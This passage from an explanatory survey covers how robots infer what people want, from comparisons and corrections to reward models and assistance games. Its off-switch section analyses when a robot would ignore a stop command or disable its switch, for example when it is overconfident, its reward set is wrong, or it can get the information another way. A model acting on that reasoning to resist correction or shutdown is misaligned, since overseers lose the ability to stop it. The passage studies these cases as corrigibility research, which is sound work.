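A person may also need several pushes to make one correction, such as lifting a robot's arm over an obstacle and then lowering it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) infers the weights from the whole ordered series of pushes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) lets people combine pushes with demonstrations and comparisons. In its user study, 15 people used this approach to teach a robot arm tasks such as scooping and pouring.

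### Choosing what to ask

Comparisons take less skill than demonstrations because the person doesn't have to operate the robot, but each answer gives little information. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person never errs, one answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane in the space of possible weights. A good question places that plane so that it divides the weights that are still possible.

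The usual method is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure that the probing cars used to study other drivers. In the laptop example, asking about the two routes yields 0.41 bits on average. Asking about two equally good routes around the laptop, one on each side, would yield nothing, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the owner minds.

The question would be more informative if the detour were less attractive. If going around were worth 1 instead of 2, an owner who minds would still clearly prefer it, but an owner who doesn't would now clearly prefer the direct route, so the expected gain would rise to 0.47 bits. The robot could instead set off over the laptop and see whether the owner stops the arm, which yields 0.41 bits, the same as the original question. A stop is stronger evidence than an answer but less likely, and this method puts the laptop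 at risk.

As Jeon and colleagues recount, researchers were actively choosing which comparisons to ask for by 2016, and in 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a computer construct pairs of paths from scratch. Jeon and colleagues extended the calculation to choosing which kind of signal to ask for. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The robot can also count the person's time against each kind of signal, which matters because a demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison.

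### The written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a choice, which the designer makes based on the situations used to test it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, concluded that the robot should trust the written reward only in those situations.

In their example, a designer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The maps she tests the robot on contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later drives into lava that lies on its direct route to the target.

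*Inverse reward design* starts by asking how likely Alice would have been to write this reward if she had really wanted something else. Let w be a candidate for the true reward:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the test maps)

The reward-rational rule applies here too. The options are all the rewards Alice could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it would have produced in her tests. A true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same result on maps without lava, so the robot can't tell from Alice's choice which is correct. It becomes confident about dirt and grass but remains uncertain about lava.

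Uncertainty about the reward for lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The average value of lava is 0, so the direct route has an expected score of −3 and the detour scores −9. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives through the lava.

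Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case:

path = the path that maximises (the lowest reward that any plausible w gives it)

In the worst case the direct route scores −3 − 20 = −23, so the robot takes the detour.

If the unfamiliar squares are harmless, the robot's caution loses it 6 points. If they are gold worth 10 points each, the direct route would have scored 17, which is 26 more than the robot's route. The researchers acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and they expect it will need to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same assumption about how designers choose a reward.

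The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each path with. If it compares each path with staying where it is, it will stay put whenever it is unsure enough. If it compares each path with its typical behaviour on the test maps, it falls back on familiar routes. The second comparison did best in a preliminary experiment, which the researchers attribute to the new maps being much like the old ones.

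The main experiments used small grid maps. The test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square, but it still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets, since it could mistake lava for a target.

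No person designed a reward in these experiments. The method also works only if some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to the true reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) called the results promising on toy problems, which still seems accurate.

People, like types of terrain, can be missing from the environment in which a designer tunes the reward. A designer who tunes a delivery robot in empty corridors provides no evidence about how close it may pass to a child. Inverse reward design would make the robot keep its distance, which is sensible when one child is in the corridor. In a crowd, the same caution would make the robot freeze, so it needs other evidence about what people accept.

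### The objective in robots that imitate

Many recent robots have no written reward to interpret. Their developers train a large network by behaviour cloning, as Carroll and colleagues did to get their human proxies. The objective is

the sum over recorded steps of log π(demonstrated action | camera images, instruction)

where π is the policy. This total measures resemblance to the recordings. Nothing in it represents a spilled cup or a frightened bystander, so the demonstrators' care for the people around them reaches the robot only through their recorded movements. If they worked in rooms with nobody else present, the recordings contain very little of it.

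Imitation also leaves many robots unreliable, so developers increasingly train them further with reinforcement learning. That requires a reward, which brings the difficulties described in the second section. Until recently, a person had to score each attempt or write a separate formula for each task. In 2026, two groups published general *reward models*, networks that score a robot's attempt from a video and the instruction it was given.

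### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, first had to find examples of failure. Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained on those alone has little reason to give a low score. The team produced failures from successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot.
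- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway.

Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The team added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures. The training set had 45,072 examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The team used it to train two versions of an open vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

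On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.91. All the other models date from 2025 or earlier.

RoboReward's lead over GPT-5 mini is small, and the test may favour both models. GPT-5 mini helped generate and screen the examples, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. The RoboArena examples are a fairer test because their scores came from people. RoboReward's error on those examples was 0.77, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.86.

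The team then used the larger model to train a real arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy learned by imitation and practised each task for 6,000 steps. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
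| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per cell, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly chance, but the gain over no further training is too large to be chance. Scoring errors help explain the Gemini model's poor results, because a robot that learns from wrong scores can learn to repeat failed attempts. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

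### Robometer

RoboReward gives one score at the end of an attempt. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted a score for every moment, so that a robot could learn which part of an attempt went wrong. In a successful demonstration, each frame can be scored by how far through the recording it comes, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. This rule doesn't work for failed attempts, in which a robot may pick up a marker, carry it most of the way and drop it.

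The team solved this by using failures only in comparisons. Their model, Robometer, learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations. It also learns to identify which of two videos better fulfils an instruction, which doesn't require anyone to score the failures. Each pair matches a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The training set contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body, including many failures.

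To test the model, the team recorded 976 new videos at three institutions and checked whether it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The score is the number of pairs ordered correctly minus the number ordered incorrectly, as a share of all pairs, and resembles the one Muslimani and colleagues gave their practitioners. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. If there were no ties, Robometer would have ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% and 74% for the RoboReward models.

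Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the larger data set seem to have helped. Robometer also relied heavily on the comparisons. A version that learned only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Training with Robometer raised a real robot arm's success on a one-step task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, while training with RoboReward's smaller model raised it to 55%. On a two-step task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. Each success rate is again based on 20 trials, and Robometer's developers ran the comparison themselves.

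### What the reward models leave out

Both models measure whether the robot did the task. RoboReward's scores depend only on the final state, so an arm that swings a knife past someone's face and then sets it down correctly gets a 5. Adding "keep away from the child" to the instruction wouldn't help much, because the final state doesn't show how close the arm came to the child.

Robometer's input does cover the whole movement, but the model was trained to rate progress and success, and a robot can pass close to a bystander without reducing either. Liang and colleagues write that the model isn't trained to recognise safety-critical states and has no direct information about contact forces, which were the problem with the itch-scratching robot. They suggest adding an output trained on safety labels.

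Such an output would give a second number, but somebody would still have to decide how much progress justifies a given risk. Pushes, stop commands and comparisons from people nearby could provide evidence about that, but neither project collected any.

### Cars that drive like their owners

Developers have started to fit the trade-off to individual drivers. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 drivers in 20 simulated traffic situations, such as merging and overtaking, and had each fill in a questionnaire about their background and habits. They did not ask for comparisons. One network turns each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for recorded driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same driver and different otherwise. The car's policy takes the questionnaire's numbers as input, so it can imitate someone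 whose driving it has never seen.

The passenger can also give instructions, such as "I'm in a rush". These change the reward with which the researchers fine-tune the policy:

R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

A language model proposes the weights for each instruction and situation, and an expert reviews them.

The team trained the system on 25 drivers and reported results for four people, two of whom were not among the 25. They sorted all the drivers into groups by style and checked whether the car's driving fell into the same group as the person's own. It did on 11 of 12 routes for each of the familiar drivers and on 10 of 12 for each of the new ones. An earlier method that adjusts only the weights on speed and comfort matched the right group on between 3 and 7 routes. Ten raters scored how closely the car's driving resembled each person's own, with averages of 7.8 to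 8.7 out of 10.

The raters judged resemblance, but people may not want to be driven the way they drive. Someone who brakes late may dislike late braking as a passenger, because they no longer know when it will start.

Instructions also had clear effects. The car averaged 7.7 metres a second with aggressive instructions and 6.2 with conservative ones. With aggressive instructions it also followed other vehicles more closely and completed fewer routes successfully (67% rather than 72%). When one driver's car received aggressive instructions in emergency-braking situations, its overall driving score fell from 95 to 84.

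The safety term is part of the reason. It is 1 if the time to a collision at present speeds is above a threshold and 0 if it is below, and the threshold depends on the passenger's instruction. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres a second, which leaves 2.5 seconds. The car scores 0 for safety if the threshold is 3 seconds, but 1 if it is 2 seconds. The passenger's instruction to hurry therefore changes what counts as safe for the driver in front, who has no say in it.

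Jeon and colleagues had warned that, although adapting to the user may suit a robot at home, designers of cars might need to put some constraints beyond the user's control. *Drive My Way* does this through its expert review and upper limits on the parameters for each style. Its reward still has no term for how the manoeuvre affects anyone outside the car.

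## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

The methods in the previous section mostly model the person as Boltzmann-rational, and the designer picks the value of β, the options and the features. If any of these is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong objective, and further observation may only make it more confident.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Suppose someone at the kitchen counter takes the cup every time. They probably want the cup and know how to get it, but other explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

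| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The cup | Picks the best option |
| The plate | Always picks the worst option |
| Neither more than the other | Reaches for the cup out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. They define a *planner*, p, as the rule a person uses to turn a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A robot that only watches the person can learn at most π, and for any reward, some planner would produce π.

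Watching the person in more situations resolves some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one. If the cup and the plate swap places and the person takes the cup again, all three rows of the table still fit the person's behaviour. The harm can also be large, because whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy.

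Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both in a sensible explanation takes only a few extra characters, so simplicity can't separate someone who wants the cup from someone who wants the plate and always errs. The habit explanation is even simpler, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to state how strongly each bias affects the person, for example that an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

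The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture that the paper supports with informal arguments, and the results assume a reasonable programming language. The point about reversed signs relies on much less, and it is enough to show that simplicity doesn't solve the problem in general.

Modest assumptions about people narrow the choice considerably. In the Boltzmann-rational model, reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the designer has to require that β is positive. This assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the person who always errs. Ten cups in a row also make indifference unlikely, since an indifferent person would do that about one time in a thousand.

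Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of reply. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The practical question, then, is how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

### Wrong about how people make mistakes

In the cup-or-plate example, suppose the person wants the plate and has a β of 0.25, perhaps because they are tired or talking to someone. They move left, towards the cup, with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. After one such move, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the cup a probability of 88%, while a robot with the right β would give it only 62%.

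More moves help, but slowly. The robot with the wrong β is at least 88% sure of the wrong object in 32% of cases after three moves, and still in 10% of cases after 25. Random mistakes eventually average out, but a robot that fetches things has to act long before then.

Systematic mistakes don't average out. The short-sighted person in the handover example takes a mug by the handle and then has to twist their arm at the shelf. If they do this every day, a robot that assumes they plan ahead will grow more confident that they don't mind the strain.

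In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many such biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and overestimating one's control over chance. When the simulated person had one of these biases and the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality, the robot's estimate of the reward could be worse than if it had ignored the person. A robot that assumed the right type of bias often did much better, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. Assuming one form of short-sightedness also worked reasonably well when the simulated person had a different form.

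A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Suppose the cup is worth either 1 or 3 more to them than the plate. Someone who never errs takes the cup every time in both cases, so the robot can't tell which is true. Someone with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the robot can infer how much more they value the cup from how often they choose the plate.

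Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated motorway merge with four possible sets of reward weights. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their weights. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same, except those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake. The robot assigned the true weights a geometric average probability of about 0.50 after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.25, no better than chance, after watching those who planned seven.

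The robot knew each driver's planning horizon in this test, and no real people took part. The result is therefore a reason to study people's biases more closely, but it does not show that unmodelled mistakes are harmless. Chan and colleagues also suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but this would need testing with people.

### How much a small error matters

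No model of a person will be perfect, so reward inference is only useful if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about whether this holds. It measures error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

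The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions. However small the permitted model error, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within it but still causes the robot to infer badly wrong weights. The squared error in those weights exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights, so it can be arbitrarily large if the candidates are unbounded.

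For example, suppose people set a dial between 0 and 1, usually near their ideal setting. People whose ideal is almost exactly 0 are also strongly drawn to 0.9, but only within a range so narrow that they rarely land in it, so this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. When someone sets the dial to exactly 0.9, the best explanation is an ideal near 0, but a robot that doesn't know about the quirk infers an ideal near 1.

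The proof places such quirks exactly on the actions that the robot happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their encouraging result excludes it by adding a condition:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

The average covers the states that the person visits. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, halving the model error halves the upper limit on the squared error.

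Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this seemingly mild condition. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For example, if a person with two possible actions and rewards of at most 1 has a discount factor of 0.95, and the robot assumes 0.99, the paper's formula for short-sightedness guarantees only that the model error is below 320. An error of 1 would already be substantial.

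The experiments tested more ordinary biases. In three small grids, simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control chose between a nearby reward and a distant goal. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The same was true in the game Lunar Lander, where the robot inferred the position of the landing pad from the flying of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

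Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network to stand in for the real person and gave the robot a series of human models, each mixing the network with a near-perfect pilot. As the network's share of the mix rose, the error in the inferred landing position fell.

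This supports the idea that better models lead to better inference, but the test conditions were favourable. Each model in the series was a direct step towards the truth, whereas real improvements might correct one bias and leave another in place. The reward also had only one unknown parameter.

### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. In the previous section, an arm carrying coffee started moving over a laptop, and the owner's silence lowered the robot's belief that the owner minded from 0.5 to 0.22. If the owner was out of the room, silence was their only option, and the belief should have stayed at 0.5.

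*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In the worst cases, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone guides the coffee arm by hand and, from where they stand, can show only two paths, one that spends 3 seconds above the laptop and one that spends 4. They dislike having coffee above the laptop, so they show the 3-second path. Each second is worth −1 to a person who minds and +1 to a person who likes it, β = 1, and the robot starts with even odds. If the robot knows which two paths the person could show, it becomes 73% sure that they mind. If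 it instead thinks they could choose between 0, 1 and 3 seconds, they seem to have picked the path with the most time above the laptop, and the robot becomes 96% sure that they like having coffee there.

In simulated grids with lava, Freedman and colleagues compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned had it known the person's real options. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

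| Who had the best option | The robot's list | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the robot's list | Omits some of the person's options | 2.06 | 24.7 |
| Only on the robot's list | Includes all of the person's options | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Both | Omits some of the person's options | 0.00 | 1.2 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because the robot's wrong belief often led to the same behaviour as the right one. A few very large losses account for the high average in the first row. The researchers also prove that wrong lists do no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each mistake is as likely as its reverse.

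Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, so that the designer is less likely to leave out something the person can do, as in the first row. But the robot that misjudged the shopper failed because its list was too long. They also suggest having the robot check with the person when a combination of options and choice seems unlikely, which would address both mistakes.

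### Corrections about something the robot can't represent

Sometimes the person cares about a feature that isn't in the robot's objective. Suppose a robot arm's reward includes the height of a cup but not its tilt. The person twists the cup upright and accidentally pushes it down a little. The learning rule from the previous section uses only the change in height, so the robot starts carrying the cup lower. The person then has to undo that change, and the cup is still tilted.

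Keeping a probability for every set of weights doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the robot was given. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β together with the weights. If some set of weights explains what the person did, β is high for that set. If the person's actions look random under every set, β is low for all of them, and the robot can conclude that its objective is missing something.

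This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, the robot therefore works out the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

Let k, the number of directions in which a person can push, be 2, and let λ, the weight on their effort, be 1. Someone who wants the cup lower might push 3 units down and 0.5 sideways. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup as much, so β = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. Someone who pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways gets β = 2 / (2 × 16) = 0.06, because so much of their effort had no effect that the robot can represent. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, and it changes its weights less when that probability is lower.

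Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the estimated β (p = 0.005), but they did not think the robot understood them better or did the task better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction about tilt still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

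A separate set of demonstrations by 12 people showed two ways the estimate can mislead. People who kept the cup away from their bodies sometimes also kept it away from a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for people, so some of these demonstrations made it confident that the laptop was the reason. Conversely, people asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, although the robot had the right feature. In both cases, more varied demonstrations helped.

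### Letting confidence fall

A low β is also useful when the robot only has to keep out of someone's way. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits the person, rather than how rational the person is. Someone who swerves around spilled coffee is acting sensibly, but the swerve looks like a mistake to a robot that can't see the spill.

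This robot, like the one in the first section's grocery-store example, updates a belief over several values of β, here about ten. Suppose a robot knows that someone wants the plate, which is on the right, and thinks β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. It predicts that they will move right next with probability 0.75. If they move left twice, its belief in the lower β rises to 0.91, and the predicted probability of moving right falls to 0.65. For a person crossing a room, the same change spreads the prediction over a wider area, so the robot leaves more space. The robot also gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can recover.

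The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared this method with one fixed high β and one fixed low β:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. It also stayed further from people than the other two and finished sooner.
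- When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β finished several seconds sooner.

The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, so the test doesn't show how the method works when a person and a drone influence each other. The planner also underestimates the risk of a whole path because it counts only the riskiest moment. It rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, but ten independent moments at 1% each would give a total risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues expect constant replanning to offset this.

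*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same kind of update to the region a robot must avoid. The system's designers choose the lowest β based on how wide a range of human actions they want to guard against when confidence is low.

### Asking the person

A wider prediction keeps a robot out of trouble but doesn't tell it what the person wants. In 2026, one research group published two methods for finding out by asking. Both give each feature its own β, because someone who demonstrates a task can't attend to everything at once. The probability of a demonstrated path then depends on

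β₁θ₁ × feature₁ + β₂θ₂ × feature₂ + …

If the path's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about that distance (θ for that feature is near zero), or they may not have been paying attention (β is near zero). The model's predictions depend only on the product of β and θ, so the demonstrations can't show which explanation is right, a small-scale case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

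In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where that feature does or doesn't matter. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. It gives the new demonstrations more weight when learning about the feature it named, and the old ones more weight when learning about the rest.

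Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each gave extra demonstrations after the robot named a feature, after it showed them what it had learned, and with no guidance. The table shows how much the demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, as a share of the range between the worst and best paths.

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Change in quality |
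|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +2.1% |
| Showed what it had learned | −1.6% |
| Gave no guidance | −1.8% |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. Extra demonstrations without that guidance made the robot slightly worse on average, so just asking people to try again isn't a safe default. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, so the study tested whether the question helped but not whether the robot could find its own gaps. Participants also knew all four objectives in advance, which ruled out the possibility that they didn't care.

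*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask the person to compare two paths. The robot forms a new starting belief by keeping what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, assuming that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discarding its estimate for the poorly demonstrated ones. The usual search for the most informative question then finds pairs of paths that differ in the poorly demonstrated features, and the robot tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this method beat standard comparison learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

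An answer is also behaviour, so the robot still has to assume that people usually mean what they say and attend to what the robot points out. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about tilt if it isn't on the list. The β estimate by Bobu and colleagues could show that something is missing, but not what. The robot would then need to ask an open question and turn the reply into a new feature.

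## Helping a person whose goal the robot cannot see

Most of the robots in the last two sections learned what a person wanted before acting on it, so a designer had to decide when they should stop asking and start helping. In an *assistance game*, the robot makes that decision itself as part of pursuing its objective.

### One reward that only the person knows

The person and the robot act in the same world and share one reward function, r(x, u_R, u_H; θ). The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a belief about it and learns more from what the person does. Both try to maximise

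J(π_H, π_R) = the expected total of r(x, u_R, u_H; θ) over the whole interaction

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues see an advantage over training on people's ratings, because the total reward depends on the person's actual goal, θ, and the robot therefore gains nothing by fooling someone into approving bad work.

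Suppose a robot arm helps someone pack a bag. It thinks they are going hiking with probability 0.6 and to the beach with probability 0.4. Packing their boots is worth 10 for a hike and −12 for the beach, where the boots would take up the towels' space. A water bottle is worth 3 on either trip. The robot has at least three plans:

- Pack the boots and the bottle at once, for an average of 1.2 + 3 = 4.2.
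- Ask where the person is going, which costs 1 for the interruption, and pack the boots only for a hike. This averages −1 + 6 + 3 = 8.
- Pack the bottle, watch what the person packs next, and then decide about the boots. If the person's next item gives the destination away, this averages 3 + 6 = 9.

The third plan is best, and if the person's next item were likely to be a toothbrush, the robot should ask. The robot doesn't need the bonus for information that Sadigh and colleagues gave their probing car, because information is valuable here only through the better packing it leads to.

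The person also benefits when the robot understands their goal. A hiker packing a bag might put the trail map in first, even though the packing order doesn't matter, so that the robot recognises they are going hiking and fetches the boots.

### Why the robot would accept being stopped

If the person can stop the robot as it reaches for the boots, the robot has three options. It can go ahead at once, which is worth 1.2 on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or hold up the boots and wait. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person stops the robot exactly when the boots would be a mistake.

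Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved that this holds for any belief the robot might have. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting for a perfect judge gains

the smaller of: P(good) × average gain if good, and P(bad) × average loss if bad

In the example, the gain is 4.8, which is the smaller of 6 and 4.8 and also the difference between 6 and 1.2. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An earlier proposal, from 2015, was to adjust the robot's utility function directly. At best, that made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

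The argument holds only if the person's decisions depend on what is good for them. If they let the robot continue with probability p whatever the destination, waiting would be worth 1.2p, which is never more than going ahead is worth. The robot would then have no reason to let them switch it off.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

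0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This stays above 1.2 until the person errs 44% of the time. But the error rate the robot will tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident, and reaches zero when it is certain. If it is 95% sure of the hike, going ahead is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 6% is enough to make it ignore the person.

A robot should sometimes ignore the person it is helping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a confident robot reasons the same way whether or not its confidence is justified.

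*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore drops the assumption that the robot's set of possible rewards is correct. Suppose the packing robot's designer forgot about beaches, so the robot thinks the boots are worth either 10 or 2. The robot is still uncertain, but a stop command would be a mistake under either value, so it packs the boots anyway. A robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown instructions would stop regardless of what it believed.

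Deferring every time may not be best, even with a rational person and a correct model. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. Modern code crashes the old system, which is worth −5. Suppose that code that fits is worth 3 and old code on the new system is worth −1. If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code is about to run. Their best policy is to stop it on version 1.0 and let it continue on 2.0, which averages 0.5. If the assistant runs old code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.25. With these values, an assistant that could tell the person which code it had could average 1.5 by always waiting.

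Another condition, noted in the original off-switch work and again in *The Veto Variable* (2026), is that the robot cannot get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable its switch, find out, and then decide. For a packing robot, waiting is worth 4.9 if the person errs 10% of the time, while disabling the switch and then reading the destination off a train ticket would be worth 6.

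The argument gives a robot a reason to accept correction while it has real doubts and thinks the person's judgement is informative, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will have doubts when it should. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the model to robots that can block a shutdown or cause one. The aim is a robot that people can safely turn off, that neither prevents nor causes a shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well.

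### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Finding the robot's best policy is the same kind of hard problem that the probing cars faced, even when the person's policy is fixed. Earlier assistance games therefore had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400.

The task takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see the plan of a house, but the assistant can't. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. The assistant can help with some work, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final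 decorations.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. An assistant trained this way easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden. The shared reward depended heavily on the person's actions, which made the effect of the assistant's own actions hard to detect. Even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong and lost a point. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned mainly to leave blocks alone.

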